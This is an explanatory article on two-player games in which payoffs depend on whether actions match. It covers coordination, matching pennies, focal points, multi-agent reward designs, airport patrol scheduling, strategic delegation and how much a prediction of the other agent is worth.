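# Preferences for matching or differing from another agent's action, and the incentive to predict that agent

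## Games whose payoffs depend on whether two actions match

In some of the games that game theory studies, payoffs depend on whether two agents take the same action. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right. Two aircraft that could each take either of two flight paths do better by taking different ones. A goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the penalty taker shoots, while the penalty taker wants the goalkeeper to dive to the other side. An agent has a *matching preference* if its payoff is higher when its action equals the other agent's, and a *differing preference* if its payoff is higher when the two actions differ.

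When an agent cares whether its action matches another's, what both agents want determines whether it gains by predicting the other, being predictable or hiding its choice. A driver meeting an oncoming car wants to know which side the other driver will take and has no reason to hide her own choice, whereas a penalty taker has good reason to hide his. A few very small games are enough to distinguish these cases.

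### One formula for the payoffs

Take two agents, each with two actions, A and B. They choose once, at the same time, and neither sees the other's choice first. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for an agent. An agent unsure of what the other will do goes by its expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If the agent plays a and the other plays b, its payoff is

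u(a, b) = v(a) + m if a equals b, and u(a, b) = v(a) otherwise.

The term v(a) is the value of action a on its own. The *matching stake* m is what the agent gains from a match, so it is positive if the agent prefers to match and negative if it prefers to differ. The *own-action preference* d = v(A) − v(B) is how much the agent prefers A to B, leaving aside any gain or loss from matching. Each agent has its own v, m and d, which are marked with subscripts 1 and 2 where both agents appear.

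Suppose the other agent plays A with probability q. Then A earns v(A) + mq on average and B earns v(B) + m(1 − q), so the advantage of A over B is

d + m(2q − 1).

An agent's *best response* is the action with the higher expected payoff. A's advantage over B is d + m if the other agent is certain to play A, and d − m if it is certain to play B. If d is larger than m in absolute value, both numbers have the same sign, so the agent prefers the same action whatever it expects and has no use for a forecast of the other agent. If m is larger in absolute value, the best response depends on the other agent's action, and the agent is indifferent only when q = (m − d)/(2m).

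A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. A strategy can be a single action or a *mixed strategy*, a random choice among the actions with fixed probabilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a quick way to find the equilibria in which neither agent randomises, which is to underline each agent's best payoff against each of the other's actions. Any cell of the payoff table with both numbers underlined is an equilibrium. An agent is willing to randomise between two actions only if they are equally good for it, so in a mixed equilibrium each agent's probabilities must make the other agent indifferent. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if agents may randomise.

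According to the same textbook, two rational agents may not reach an equilibrium, the standard solution of a game, even if both know the game and know that they both know it. To reach one, each needs some ability to predict the other, either by reproducing the other's reasoning (or at least its conclusion) or by learning from earlier rounds how the other tends to play.

### The cases by sign

When the own-action preferences are zero, the payoffs depend only on the stakes. If both stakes are positive, the agents are in a *coordination game*. The table below shows the payoffs when v = 0 and m = 1 for each agent. Agent 1 picks the row, agent 2 picks the column, and agent 1's payoff comes first.

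| Coordination | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both agents playing A is an equilibrium, and so is both playing B. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses by tossing a fair coin and earns 1/2 on average. This equilibrium is unstable because if either agent is even slightly more likely to play A than B, the other does best by always playing A.

Two negative stakes make an *anti-coordination game*. Here v = 1 and m = −1, so a match wipes out the payoff.

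| Anti-coordination | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

*Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings* (2013) treats these payoffs as the simplest form of the anti-coordination game. The pure equilibria are now the two outcomes in which the actions differ, and each gives both agents a payoff of 1. There is again a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent's expected payoff is 1/2.

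The game is *matching pennies* when the two players' stakes have opposite signs. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. The matcher takes both coins if they show the same side, and the evader takes both if they differ. In the formula, the matcher has v = −1 and m = 2, and the evader has v = 1 and m = −2.

| Matching pennies | Evader: A | Evader: B |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher: A | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
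| Matcher: B | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No cell is stable. From a match on A, the evader would move to B, the matcher would follow, the evader would return to A, and the matcher would follow again. To find the equilibrium, let the evader play A with probability q. The matcher's expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from A and 1 − 2q from B. If q is above 1/2, the matcher's best response is to play A every time, but then the evader should never play A, which contradicts q being above 1/2. A value below 1/2 fails in the same way with A and B exchanged, so q = 1/2. Now let the matcher play A with probability p. The evader earns 1 − 2p from A and 2p − 1 from B, and the same argument gives p = 1/2. So both agents toss a fair coin, and both earn zero on average. Against a fair coin every strategy earns the same, so tossing a coin earns an agent no more than always playing A or always playing B. But if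 either agent favored one action, the other could exploit it.

In the last case, one agent's payoff does not depend on whether the actions match. Agent 1 has m = 1 and no favourite action, while agent 2 has m = 0 and earns 1 from A and nothing from B.

| One agent indifferent to matching | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Agent 2 plays A regardless, so agent 1 matches it, and (A, A) is the only equilibrium. If agent 1 had a stake of −1 instead, it would play B. If agent 2 also had no preference for A, it would be indifferent between its actions, and any probability q would form an equilibrium together with agent 1's best response. Agent 1 would then be in roughly the same position as someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, because it would want its action to fit a fact about the world that involves no preference about the outcome.

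### When the agents also have a favourite action

Adding own-action preferences back in produces two well-known games. In the *battle of the sexes*, both agents want to match but favour different actions. In the usual story, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers a prize fight and the other a ballet. Suppose both agents have m = 2, agent 1 values A 1 more than B, and agent 2 values B 1 more than A.

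| Battle of the sexes | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, but the agents disagree about which is better. In the mixed equilibrium, each plays its own favourite with probability 3/4. They then match only three times in eight and earn 1.5 each on average, less than either would get by accepting the other's favourite.

Suppose both agents want to differ and both favour A, as when two people each want the one comfortable seat. With m = −2, v(A) = 3 and v(B) = 2 for each agent, the payoffs are as follows.

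| Both want to differ, both favour A | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| B | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

The pure equilibria are (A, B) and (B, A), and each agent prefers the one in which the other yields. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent plays A with probability 3/4 and earns 1.5 on average.

This conflict over who gives way is central to *Chicken*, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, going straight while the other driver swerves has a payoff of 1, swerving alone −1, both swerving 0, and crashing −10. Each driver prefers both swerving to swerving alone, an order that the payoff formula cannot produce with a negative m. The standard form of *Chicken* therefore needs an added term, w(b), that depends only on what the other agent does. Going straight is worse than swerving by 9 if the other driver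 goes straight, and better by 1 if the other driver swerves. These differences, −9 and 1, equal d + m and d − m, so m = −5 and d = −4. The own-action preference is for swerving because the crash is so bad. To produce the payoffs above, w must be 6 lower when the other driver goes straight than when the other driver swerves.

An agent's choice does not affect w(b), so the term drops out of every comparison between its two actions. The equilibria therefore still depend only on m and d. Either one driver swerves and the other does not, or each goes straight with probability 1/10. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) breaks two-action games down the same way, into parts for the agent's own action, the other's action and the interaction between them. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) also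 removes the terms in the other's action and fixes a unit for each agent. This reduces the game's eight payoffs to two angles, one per agent, without changing the equilibria. In the notation used here, each angle is determined by the ratio of d to m and their signs. The short formula is therefore sufficient for finding equilibria, but it omits how much an agent minds what the other does, which matters as soon as one agent can influence the other.

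In matching pennies, a player's preference for one of its own actions changes the other player's equilibrium behaviour but not its own. If the matcher prefers A with d = 1 and its stake stays at 2, it becomes indifferent between its actions at q = 1/4, so in equilibrium the evader plays A a quarter of the time instead of half. The matcher still plays each action half the time, because its probabilities have to keep the evader indifferent and the evader's payoffs haven't changed.

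### Renaming one agent's actions

With two actions, coordination and anti-coordination are the same game with one agent's actions relabeled. Suppose we keep agent 1's labels and swap agent 2's A and B. The two actions now differ wherever they used to match. Agent 1's payoff changes from v₁(a), plus m₁ on a match, to v₁(a), plus m₁ on a mismatch. This is the same as always earning v₁(a) + m₁ and losing m₁ on a match. The added constant doesn't affect any choice, so agent 1's stake has changed from m₁ to −m₁. Agent 2's stake changes to −m₂ for the same reason, and its own-action preference also changes sign because its labels were swapped.

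Swapping the two columns of the battle of the sexes table turns it into the table for two agents who want to differ and both favour A. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *Some coordination problems are harder than others*, note that their definition of a coordination game includes every two-player anti-coordination game for this reason, and *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) makes the same observation.

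Because renaming flips both stakes together, their product m₁m₂ keeps its sign, which makes it a better guide to the kind of game than either stake alone. When neither agent's d outweighs its m, a positive product gives two pure equilibria and a mixed one. A negative product gives a cycle, as in matching pennies, where one agent always gains by switching, and renaming only swaps which agent wants to match and which wants to differ. The decomposition in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* splits any pair of stakes into a common part, (m₁ + m₂)/2, which both agents share, and an opposed part, (m₁ − m₂)/2, which is pure matching pennies and is added to the first stake and subtracted from the second. The product equals the square of the common part minus the square of the opposed part, so it is positive exactly when the common part is larger in magnitude. *NfgTransformer* (2024) describes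 a neural network that represents games without regard to the names of actions. It gives coordination and anti-coordination the same representation, and does the same for matching pennies and its mirror image, but it represents coordination and matching pennies differently.

Renaming the actions doesn't help two copies of one program, which read the same labels and choose alike. It can also fail with more than two agents. If three agents share two actions and each wants to differ from both of the others, two of them must clash, whatever the actions are called. Deligkas and colleagues study large networks where each agent plays one action against all its neighbours. They show that an efficient method can find the choices with the highest total payoff for coordination, but that the problem is NP-hard for anti-coordination, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

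### More than two actions, and focal points

Even between two agents, a third action breaks the equivalence. Suppose each agent has n actions and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Whatever the other agent does, exactly one action succeeds for an agent that wants to match, while n − 1 actions succeed for an agent that wants to differ. Renaming the actions can change which ones succeed but not how many, so the two games are equivalent only if n = 2.

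In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) count n pure equilibria in the matching game and n(n − 1) in the differing game, where n is the number of actions. With ten actions, that is 10 equilibria for matching and 90 for differing. An agent that picks uniformly at random matches with probability 1/n and differs with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the other agent does. With ten actions, it succeeds 10 percent of the time in the matching game and 90 percent in the differing game. No strategy guarantees a higher rate, because if the other agent also picks uniformly at random, every action succeeds equally often. When there are many actions, an agent can therefore usually differ without predicting the other's choice, but to match reliably it needs some idea of what the other will choose.

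When two players want their actions to match, the payoffs often don't determine what each should expect the other to do, even when some matches are better than others. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two friends who cannot talk to each other earn 3 each if they meet at party A, 2 each if they meet at party B, and nothing if they miss each other. It makes sense for either friend to go to B if she is more than 60 percent confident that the other will be there. The other will be there if she is also more than 60 percent confident, and so on without end, and the payoffs don't rule out this chain of beliefs.

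People tend to resolve this circularity with a *focal point*, an option that stands out to both agents, so that each can expect the other to choose it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) tested this on a small informal sample. Two partners each had to name heads or tails without communicating, and they won only if they named the same side. One partner would win the larger prize, $3, on heads and the other on tails, which made the game a battle of the sexes. In one role 16 out of 22 people chose heads, and in the other 15 out of 22 did, although heads meant the smaller prize for one of the two groups. A random pair drawn from the two groups would have matched about 58 percent of the time, against 50 percent for coin tossing. If everyone had named the side that paid them $3, nobody would have won anything. Schelling attributed the success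 of heads to "some kind of conventional priority", similar to the habit of saying A before B but weaker.

If the partners had to name *different* sides, the game would be the same by the renaming argument, with heads and tails swapped for one partner. It is much harder for people to play, though, because heads still comes to mind first for both partners and neither can tell who should give it up. Ballestero and colleagues point out that two players in identical positions have no way to coordinate on different sides unless they can use something that distinguishes them, such as their names.

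## Why a designer would reward an agent for matching or for differing

People who build software agents or hire managers can choose the matching stake m, and they rarely care about matching for its own sake. They may reward an agent for matching so that it learns a skill, follows a convention or becomes easy for its partners to predict. Some designers pay reporters for agreeing with each other in the hope of getting honest reports. Designers may reward agents for differing so that the agents spread out over a set of tasks or give another agent varied partners to train with. Others make forecasters compete, or use matching pennies to find out which program predicts better.

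### Copying a demonstrator and keeping to a convention

An agent that copies a skilled demonstrator can acquire a skill without knowing why the demonstrator's actions work. Large language models begin training this way. At each point in a text, training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the writer's next word. The writer gains nothing from the match, so the model only has to predict. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) point out in *Wanting to be Understood* that a model trained this way, such as ChatGPT, passes on the language it learned from but would not invent a language if it had never seen one.

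Rewarding both agents for matching is harder when neither is the demonstrator. Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a reward that would make two agents seek each other out when they have no task. Their simulated agents move on a circle. Each can go left, go right or stay still, and senses only whether it is touching something, which may be the other agent, a fixed object or a "shadow" that follows the other agent at a fixed distance. Earlier researchers had rewarded agents for keeping their movements similar while they also worked on a task. Without the task, two agents can collect the whole reward by both staying still, since their movements then match.

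The DeepMind researchers avoided rewarding two motionless agents by using two rewards that require some movement. Both compare the first half of an agent's last ten steps with the second half. One rewards an agent for sensing a pattern of contacts while still and then reproducing it by moving. The other rewards an agent for making a pattern by moving and then, while still, sensing the same pattern in return. A looser version rewards any reliable connection between what an agent senses and what it does next, and between what it does and what it senses next, even if neither agent copies the other. Rewards for understanding each other led the agents to prefer each other's company, but a reward for curiosity alone did not.

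A convention is a match that a whole population keeps to. It hardly matters which side of the road drivers use or which word names an object, as long as everyone does the same. In language games for artificial agents, the designer defines successful communication and gives speaker and hearer the same reward for it. If an agent dislikes the convention, the payoff formula gives the reward needed to keep the agent following it. With m = 2 and d = −1, for example, an agent keeps to A only while the others play A more than three quarters of the time. The agent needs to know how common the convention is, but it doesn't need to predict any particular individual.

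### Being predictable to partners

An agent can also help its partners by acting in ways they can easily plan around. *ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022), short for "expectation alignment", introduces a reward for this. Its main example is a navigation task in which several agents must occupy an equal number of goals, and each agent sees only what is near it. Agents without the added reward tend to head for the same goal. The task is an anti-coordination game because the agents do better on different goals, and an agent whose choice is easy to predict lets the others choose a different one.

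To compute the reward, each agent i first trains a small neural network, f, on its own experience. The network takes the agent's current observation o and its action a, and predicts what the agent will observe next. The ideal reward would compare the actual next observation, o′, with the predictions of the neighbours' networks:

r_in = −(1/|N(i)|) × Σ ‖o′ᵢ − fⱼ(oᵢ, aᵢ)‖, summed over every j in N(i).

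N(i) is the set of agents that i can see, including itself, and the double bars measure the distance between two observations. The reward is zero if every prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. In practice the agents train separately and agent i cannot use agent j's network, so it uses its own and feeds it only the part of the scene that it believes j can also see. The total reward is r_ex + βr_in, where r_ex is the task reward and β is a small weight. For adversaries, Ma and colleagues reverse the sign, so an agent earns more when its next observation is far from the prediction.

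The formula differs slightly from the intuition behind it. Ma and colleagues describe a neighbour that expects agent i to move up towards a goal, and they want i to earn more for going up than for going down. But the network receives the action as an input, so it predicts the action's result rather than which action the agent will choose. The agent therefore earns the reward for taking actions whose results its own network can predict. This may well make the agent easier for similar agents to predict, but it doesn't directly reward the agent for doing what a partner expects.

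There were six tasks, five in a simple two-dimensional world and one in a football simulator:

- In the first navigation task, three identical agents try to occupy three goals.
- In the second, there are four agents, two of them big and slow and two small and fast.
- In physical deception, two agents try to occupy a goal without revealing to an adversary which landmark it is.
- In predator-prey, two agents flee from two slower adversaries.
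- In keep-away, two agents hold a goal while two adversaries try to push them off it.
- In football, three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper.

Ma and colleagues tested three versions of their reward: one for matching the agent's own expectations, one for matching its team's expectations, and one for defying its adversaries' expectations. They compared these with the task reward alone and with two curiosity rewards, which an agent gets for being surprised. They trained each method five times. The table shows the average task reward in testing, excluding the added rewards, and the standard errors.

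| Task | Task reward only | Better curiosity reward | Best ELIGN version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, identical agents | 139.1 ± 13.6 | 133.9 ± 7.7 | 155.9 ± 5.1 (own) |
| Navigation, mixed agents | 284.4 ± 12.8 | 286.2 ± 10.0 | 311.7 ± 10.9 (team) |
| Physical deception | 93.6 ± 8.6 | 85.3 ± 11.9 | 101.7 ± 6.3 (team) |
| Predator-prey | −4.7 ± 2.4 | −3.6 ± 1.8 | −2.5 ± 1.7 (adversaries) |
| Keep-away | 4.6 ± 3.3 | 11.9 ± 2.9 | 19.5 ± 5.1 (adversaries) |
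| Football | 0.020 ± 0.001 | 0.024 ± 0.004 | 0.025 ± 0.001 (adversaries) |

A version of ELIGN came first on every task, but the table uses the best of three versions for each task, and many of the leads are small compared with the errors. The lead over the task reward alone is more than twice the standard error of the difference only in keep-away and football, where the lead over curiosity is much less clear. The results broadly fit what the payoffs would suggest, since predictability helped agents that had only partners and unpredictability did best in three of the four contests.

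To test how the reward helps, Ma and colleagues started all the agents at the centre of a circle of goals, so that each agent was equally far from every goal. In the three-agent task, the average score was 110.3 with the reward and 97.5 without it. Agents with the reward moved towards separate goals, while those without it moved towards the same one. The reward also helped, on average, when agents worked with partners from other training runs. It worked less well with six agents of mixed sizes and speeds, perhaps because neighbours with different bodies are harder to predict. In that test, curiosity scored 702.7 and the better ELIGN version scored 646.7. Ma and colleagues did not test agents with malicious teammates, who could exploit an agent that is easy to predict.

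*DCIR* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) criticises ELIGN for not letting an agent decide when to act like a teammate and when to act differently. In its example, two of four agents head straight for goals they can see, while the other two should hold back and explore. Each explorer needs to act like the other explorer and unlike the two that go ahead. The reward in *DCIR* is a factor α times the KL divergence between the probabilities with which two agents would choose each action in the same situation. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical. A positive α rewards acting differently and a negative α rewards acting alike, so α works like a matching stake with the sign reversed. A second neural network, trained to raise the task reward, sets α for each teammate at every step.

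In a pilot test, 75 percent of agents trained with existing methods such as ELIGN acted alike when the test required it, and 69 percent acted differently when the test required that. The new reward raised these figures to 88 and 97 percent. But computing it during training requires information about what each agent would do in another's place, whereas agents can train separately with ELIGN.

### Spreading agents over tasks, and varying training partners

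Users choosing servers, firms choosing market niches and robots choosing positions in a football team all do better if they avoid crowded options. Grenager, Powers and Shoham call these situations *dispersion games* in a 2002 paper, reprinted in Shoham (2005), *Representation and Computation with Decision*. Dispersion games extend the anti-coordination game to any number of agents and actions. The best outcomes are those in which no agent could move to a less crowded action. With n agents and n actions, this means each agent has an action to itself, which can happen in n! ways.

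A designer would like the agents to find one of these arrangements quickly without communicating. If every agent chooses at random in each round until no two clash, the expected number of rounds is nⁿ/n!, or about 2,756 for ten agents. The agents finish much sooner if each one keeps its action when nobody else chose it, and otherwise chooses at random among the actions chosen by no agent or by more than one. Grenager, Powers and Shoham proved that the expected number of rounds is then less than about 2.7n, and in their simulations it grew only logarithmically with n.

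This rule involves no forecasting. The authors also tried fictitious play, in which each agent predicts the others' actions from how often they have chosen each one, then picks the best response. Every agent assumed that the others chose with fixed probabilities, but they were all adjusting to each other, and play often cycled. With small random disturbances added, play always settled, but the time this took grew exponentially with the number of agents. Agents that want to differ can therefore do better by randomising and then keeping the same action than by predicting each other.

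The same paper shows that a designer can reward agents for something other than the designer's aim. The authors wanted the whole group to spread out, but they rewarded each learning agent according to how many others had chosen the same action. This reward depended more closely on what the agent had done, and it was still highest when the group was fully spread out.

Who does what may matter as well as spreading out. In one of the paper's examples, three founders divide the posts of chief executive, chief operating officer and chief financial officer, and one of them, Bob, would be a terrible chief executive. They would rather have someone share that post with Bob and leave another empty than fill every post and have him be chief executive alone. A reward for differing would have to include such preferences.

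A designer may also want agents to differ so that another agent can learn from them. Suppose a driving program trains only with partners who keep left. It can learn to keep left without paying attention to them, and will then crash when it meets a driver who keeps right. If the designer rewards the training partners for acting differently from each other, the program meets both habits and has a reason to predict which one each partner will follow. Lin and colleagues based their measure of the difference between two agents on earlier work on diversity in playing styles. Such a measure can mislead, because two partners may differ in many small moves that don't matter to the learner.

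### Guards whose movements attackers cannot predict

Guards have a matching preference because they want to be where the attacker is, but they also want their movements to differ from what the attacker expects. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that helps the airport police do both. They had too few officers to cover everything, and an attacker could watch them for some time before choosing a road. The police had previously alternated their checkpoints, a pattern an observer could learn. ARMOR began scheduling checkpoints on the roads into the airport in August 2007 and dog patrols in the terminals that November.

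In ARMOR's model, the police choose which roads to check, and the attacker chooses a road or decides not to attack. The police do well if they catch the attacker at a checkpoint, and the attacker does well by choosing a road they aren't checking. A checkpoint is less likely to catch the attacker when traffic is heavy. The game resembles matching pennies, with the police as the matcher, but some roads lead to more valuable targets than others.

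The police should not check every road with the same probability, because the targets differ in value. Suppose the attacker values road A at 3 and road B at 2, and loses 4 if the police are on the road it chooses. If the police check A with probability q and B otherwise, the attacker expects 3 − 4q from A and 2 − 4(1 − q) from B. At q = 1/2, the attacker expects 1 from A and 0 from B, so it chooses A. At q = 5/8, it expects 1/2 from either road, and any other q would give it more than 1/2 on one of them. The police should therefore check A more often, although this makes them slightly easier to predict. A reward for unpredictability alone would move q back towards 1/2.

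ARMOR contains no such reward. It looks for the probabilities that give the police the highest expected payoff against attackers who know those probabilities and respond to them. In one calculation with a single checkpoint, the police's expected payoff was −1.72 with ARMOR's probabilities and −2.11 when every road was equally likely to get the checkpoint. For the dog patrols on one Friday, three units assigned with ARMOR's probabilities scored 1.37, while six units assigned to terminals with equal probability scored −1.47.

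These scores depend on the payoffs in the model and do not measure how many attacks ARMOR prevented. Pita and colleagues also report several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically involving cars carrying weapons. Officers can override the schedule, but frequent changes would undo ARMOR's weighting, so it warns them when they force a very unlikely choice or forbid a very likely one.

### Giving an agent preferences that its designer does not share

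A designer can sometimes do better by giving an agent preferences the designer doesn't share, because other agents will respond to those preferences. Economists call this *strategic delegation*.

In the battle of the sexes, agent 1 gets 3 if both agents play A, its favourite, 2 if both play B, and 1.5 on average in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose the designer of agent 1 has these payoffs but builds an agent that doesn't care about matching, with m = 0 and d = 1. This agent plays A whatever it expects agent 2 to do, so it has no incentive to predict agent 2. Agent 2 can see that agent 1 will play A, and it gets 2 from playing A and 1 from playing B, so it plays A too. The designer then gets 3, the highest payoff in the game.

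If the designer of agent 2 does the same, agent 2 always plays B and each designer gets only 1. Suppose two agents that both care about matching would end up in the mixed equilibrium. The designers are then in an anti-coordination game themselves, because each wants to remove the matching preference if the other keeps it (getting 3 instead of 1.5) and to keep it if the other removes it (getting 2 instead of 1).

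In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) found similar incentives between competing firms. The owners care only about profit, but each can reward a manager for a mixture of profit and sales, α × profit + (1 − α) × sales. The managers learn each other's contracts and then decide how much to produce. A manager who earns more for sales produces more. The rival manager expects this and produces less, which benefits the first manager's owner.

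For example, suppose the price is 13 minus total output and each unit costs 3 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 3.33 units and earns 11.1. If only one owner rewards sales, and chooses the best reward, that firm produces 5 units and earns 12.5, while its rival produces 2.5 and earns 6.25. In equilibrium both owners reward sales, with α = 1/3, and each firm produces 4 units and earns only 8.

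If the managers set prices for similar but distinct products, the incentive reverses. Each manager responds to a rival's higher price by raising their own, somewhat like an agent that wants to match, so both owners discourage sales and both earn more. Managers who set quantities move in the opposite direction from their rivals.

Strategic delegation works only if the opponent can observe or learn the agent's preferences. If it can't, changing those preferences doesn't change what the opponent does, and against a fixed opponent the designer can do no better than to use an agent that shares the designer's own preferences. In the battle of the sexes, if agent 2 expects both agents to play B, an agent that always plays A gets its designer a payoff of 1 instead of 2. Fershtman and Judd assume that the managers know each other's contracts. They argue that the contracts last long enough for rivals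 to learn them through repeated play, and that each owner wants the other side to know.

It also matters that an owner can't secretly change the contract later. In the example where one owner rewards sales, once the rival has cut its output to 2.5, the first firm would earn more by producing 3.75 than 5.

Delegation can't help the matcher's designer in matching pennies, because the evader can toss a fair coin and hold the designer's average payoff to zero whatever preferences the matcher has. A visible preference that made the matcher always play A would leave the designer worse off, because the evader would win every time.

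### Rewards as goals and rewards as training signals

In the delegation examples, the agents pursue the payoffs they receive. In machine learning, a designer often uses a reward only to shape behaviour during training and judges the result by a different measure. Ma and colleagues train agents with a reward for matching expectations but score them on the task. Lin and colleagues adjust their reward for similarity or difference in whatever way raises the task reward.

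A small extra reward can do a lot of harm if agents pursue it. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for a service they provide jointly, which is only as good as the lower choice. Both agents earn the quality of the service, which is all the designer cares about, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing lower than the other agent or 2 each for choosing the same. If both choose 7, each earns 9, but an agent that drops to 6 earns 10. At any shared level above 0, either agent gains by going one lower. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and earn 2, and Conitzer and Oesterheld expect common learning methods to end up there. With more quality levels, the same thing happens even if the bonus is tiny compared with the range of qualities.

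An agent may also finish training with a goal that differs from its reward. Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward, and more than one goal can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an agent is rewarded for matching a partner that plays A in every round of training. An agent that wants to match (m = 2, d = 0) and an agent that prefers A whatever its partner does (m = 0, d = 1) will both play A and earn the full reward. They act differently only with a partner that sometimes plays B. The first agent then benefits from predicting its partner's action, while the second has no use for a prediction because it plays A regardless. A reward for matching is therefore not enough to show that the trained agent prefers to match or has any incentive to predict. Training with partners that play both A and B would remove this particular ambiguity.

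Fernando and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in human evolution. They hypothesize that early humans gained food or safety by coordinating, and that their descendants came to want mutual understanding for its own sake. They give their simulated agents this motive from the start, so the simulations test its effects but not how it might have evolved.

Strategic delegation is also harder with trained agents because the goal an agent learns can differ from the reward it was trained on. Even if the designer publishes the reward, an opponent that wants to predict the agent still has to find out what the agent learned.

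## How much a prediction of the other agent is worth

An agent that only wants to match its partner gains from predicting the partner's action, while an agent that only wants to play A does not. For an agent that wants both, the gain may be large, small or zero. The *value of prediction* is the agent's expected payoff when it knows the partner's action before choosing, minus its best expected payoff when it doesn't.

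Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, define the value of prediction for games in which one player can simulate the other, for example because it has the other's source code. The simulator learns which action the other player will take, including the result of any random choice. Even an agent that knows the other is tossing a fair coin can gain by learning how the coin landed. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) also concerns information about a player's final choice rather than its strategy. If simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by c, it is worth doing when the value of prediction is greater than c.

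In this definition the other player's strategy stays the same whether or not anyone predicts it. This keeps the calculations simple, but they don't apply to an opponent that changes its behaviour because it expects someone to predict it.

### The value with two actions

The definition covers any payoffs, but it reduces to a short formula for an agent with a matching stake m and an own-action preference d. The formula is not in the paper by Kovařík and colleagues, but deriving it takes only a few steps. Suppose the other agent plays A with probability p, v(B) = 0 so that v(A) = d, and m is greater than |d|.

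An agent without a prediction earns d + mp on average if it always plays A, and m(1 − p) if it always plays B. Randomising earns something in between, so the agent's best average payoff is the larger of the two.

With a prediction, the agent matches every time. It earns m + d when the other plays A and m when the other plays B, which on average comes to

p(m + d) + (1 − p)m = m + pd.

This is (1 − p)(m − d) more than the agent would earn by always playing A, and p(m + d) more than by always playing B. Without a prediction it would have picked the better of the two, so the prediction adds only the smaller amount:

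value of prediction = the smaller of (1 − p)(m − d) and p(m + d).

Each product is the probability of a mistake times the payoff lost by making it. If the agent always plays A, it makes a mistake whenever the other agent plays B. It then loses m − d rather than m, because it misses the match but still gets its favourite action.

When m = 10, d = 4 and p = 0.5, always playing A earns 14 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 9. Always playing B earns 5 on average. An agent that knows what the other will do earns 14 half the time and 10 the other half, for an average of 12. The prediction is therefore worth 12 − 9 = 3.

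An agent with a differing preference of size k (so m = −k) makes mistakes in the opposite cases from a matching agent. If it always plays A, it is wrong when the other agent also plays A, which happens with probability p, and it then loses k − d. If it always plays B, it is wrong with probability 1 − p and then loses k + d. When k is greater than the size of d, the value of prediction is the smaller of p(k − d) and (1 − p)(k + d). This is the matching formula with p and 1 − p exchanged, as expected from the renaming argument.

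The table shows both values for a stake of size 10 and d = 4.

| Probability that the other plays A | Value to an agent that wants to match | Value to an agent that wants to differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A prediction is worth nothing if the other agent always takes the same action, because the first agent already knows what that action is. Suppose instead that the other agent plays A with probability p = 0.7, and that the first agent also prefers A. If the first agent wants to match, it can play A and will usually get both its preferred action and a match. If it wants to differ, its choice is harder because the other agent usually plays A. A prediction is then worth more than twice as much to it as when it wants to match.

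A prediction is worth the most when the agent would otherwise be indifferent between its two actions. For an agent that prefers to match, this happens at p = (m − d)/(2m), where the prediction is worth (m² − d²)/(2m), which is never more than half the stake. In a mixed equilibrium, each agent's probabilities make the other indifferent, so a prediction is worth more there than at any other probability. In the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, the matcher earns 0 on average by guessing and would earn 1 by knowing the other agent's action. In the battle of the sexes, a prediction would raise an agent's payoff from 1.5 to 2.25.

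The payoffs in *Chicken* required an extra term, w(b), for how much an agent minds what the other does. This term doesn't affect the value of prediction, because the agent receives it with or without a prediction. If the other driver goes straight one time in ten, a driver who can predict when this will happen gets an average payoff of 0.8 instead of −0.1.

### Weather forecasts and a rival's bid

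Weather forecasters use the same calculation. In a model described by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, a user can pay C for protection or risk losing L if bad weather comes, which has probability p. Without a forecast, the user's lowest average expense is the smaller of C and pL. With a perfect forecast, the user pays for protection only when it is needed, and spends pC on average. The saving is the smaller of (1 − p)C and p(L − C), which is the matching formula with m = L/2 and d = L/2 − C. If protection costs $10 a day, the possible loss is $50 and bad weather comes three days in ten, a perfect forecast saves an average of $7 a day.

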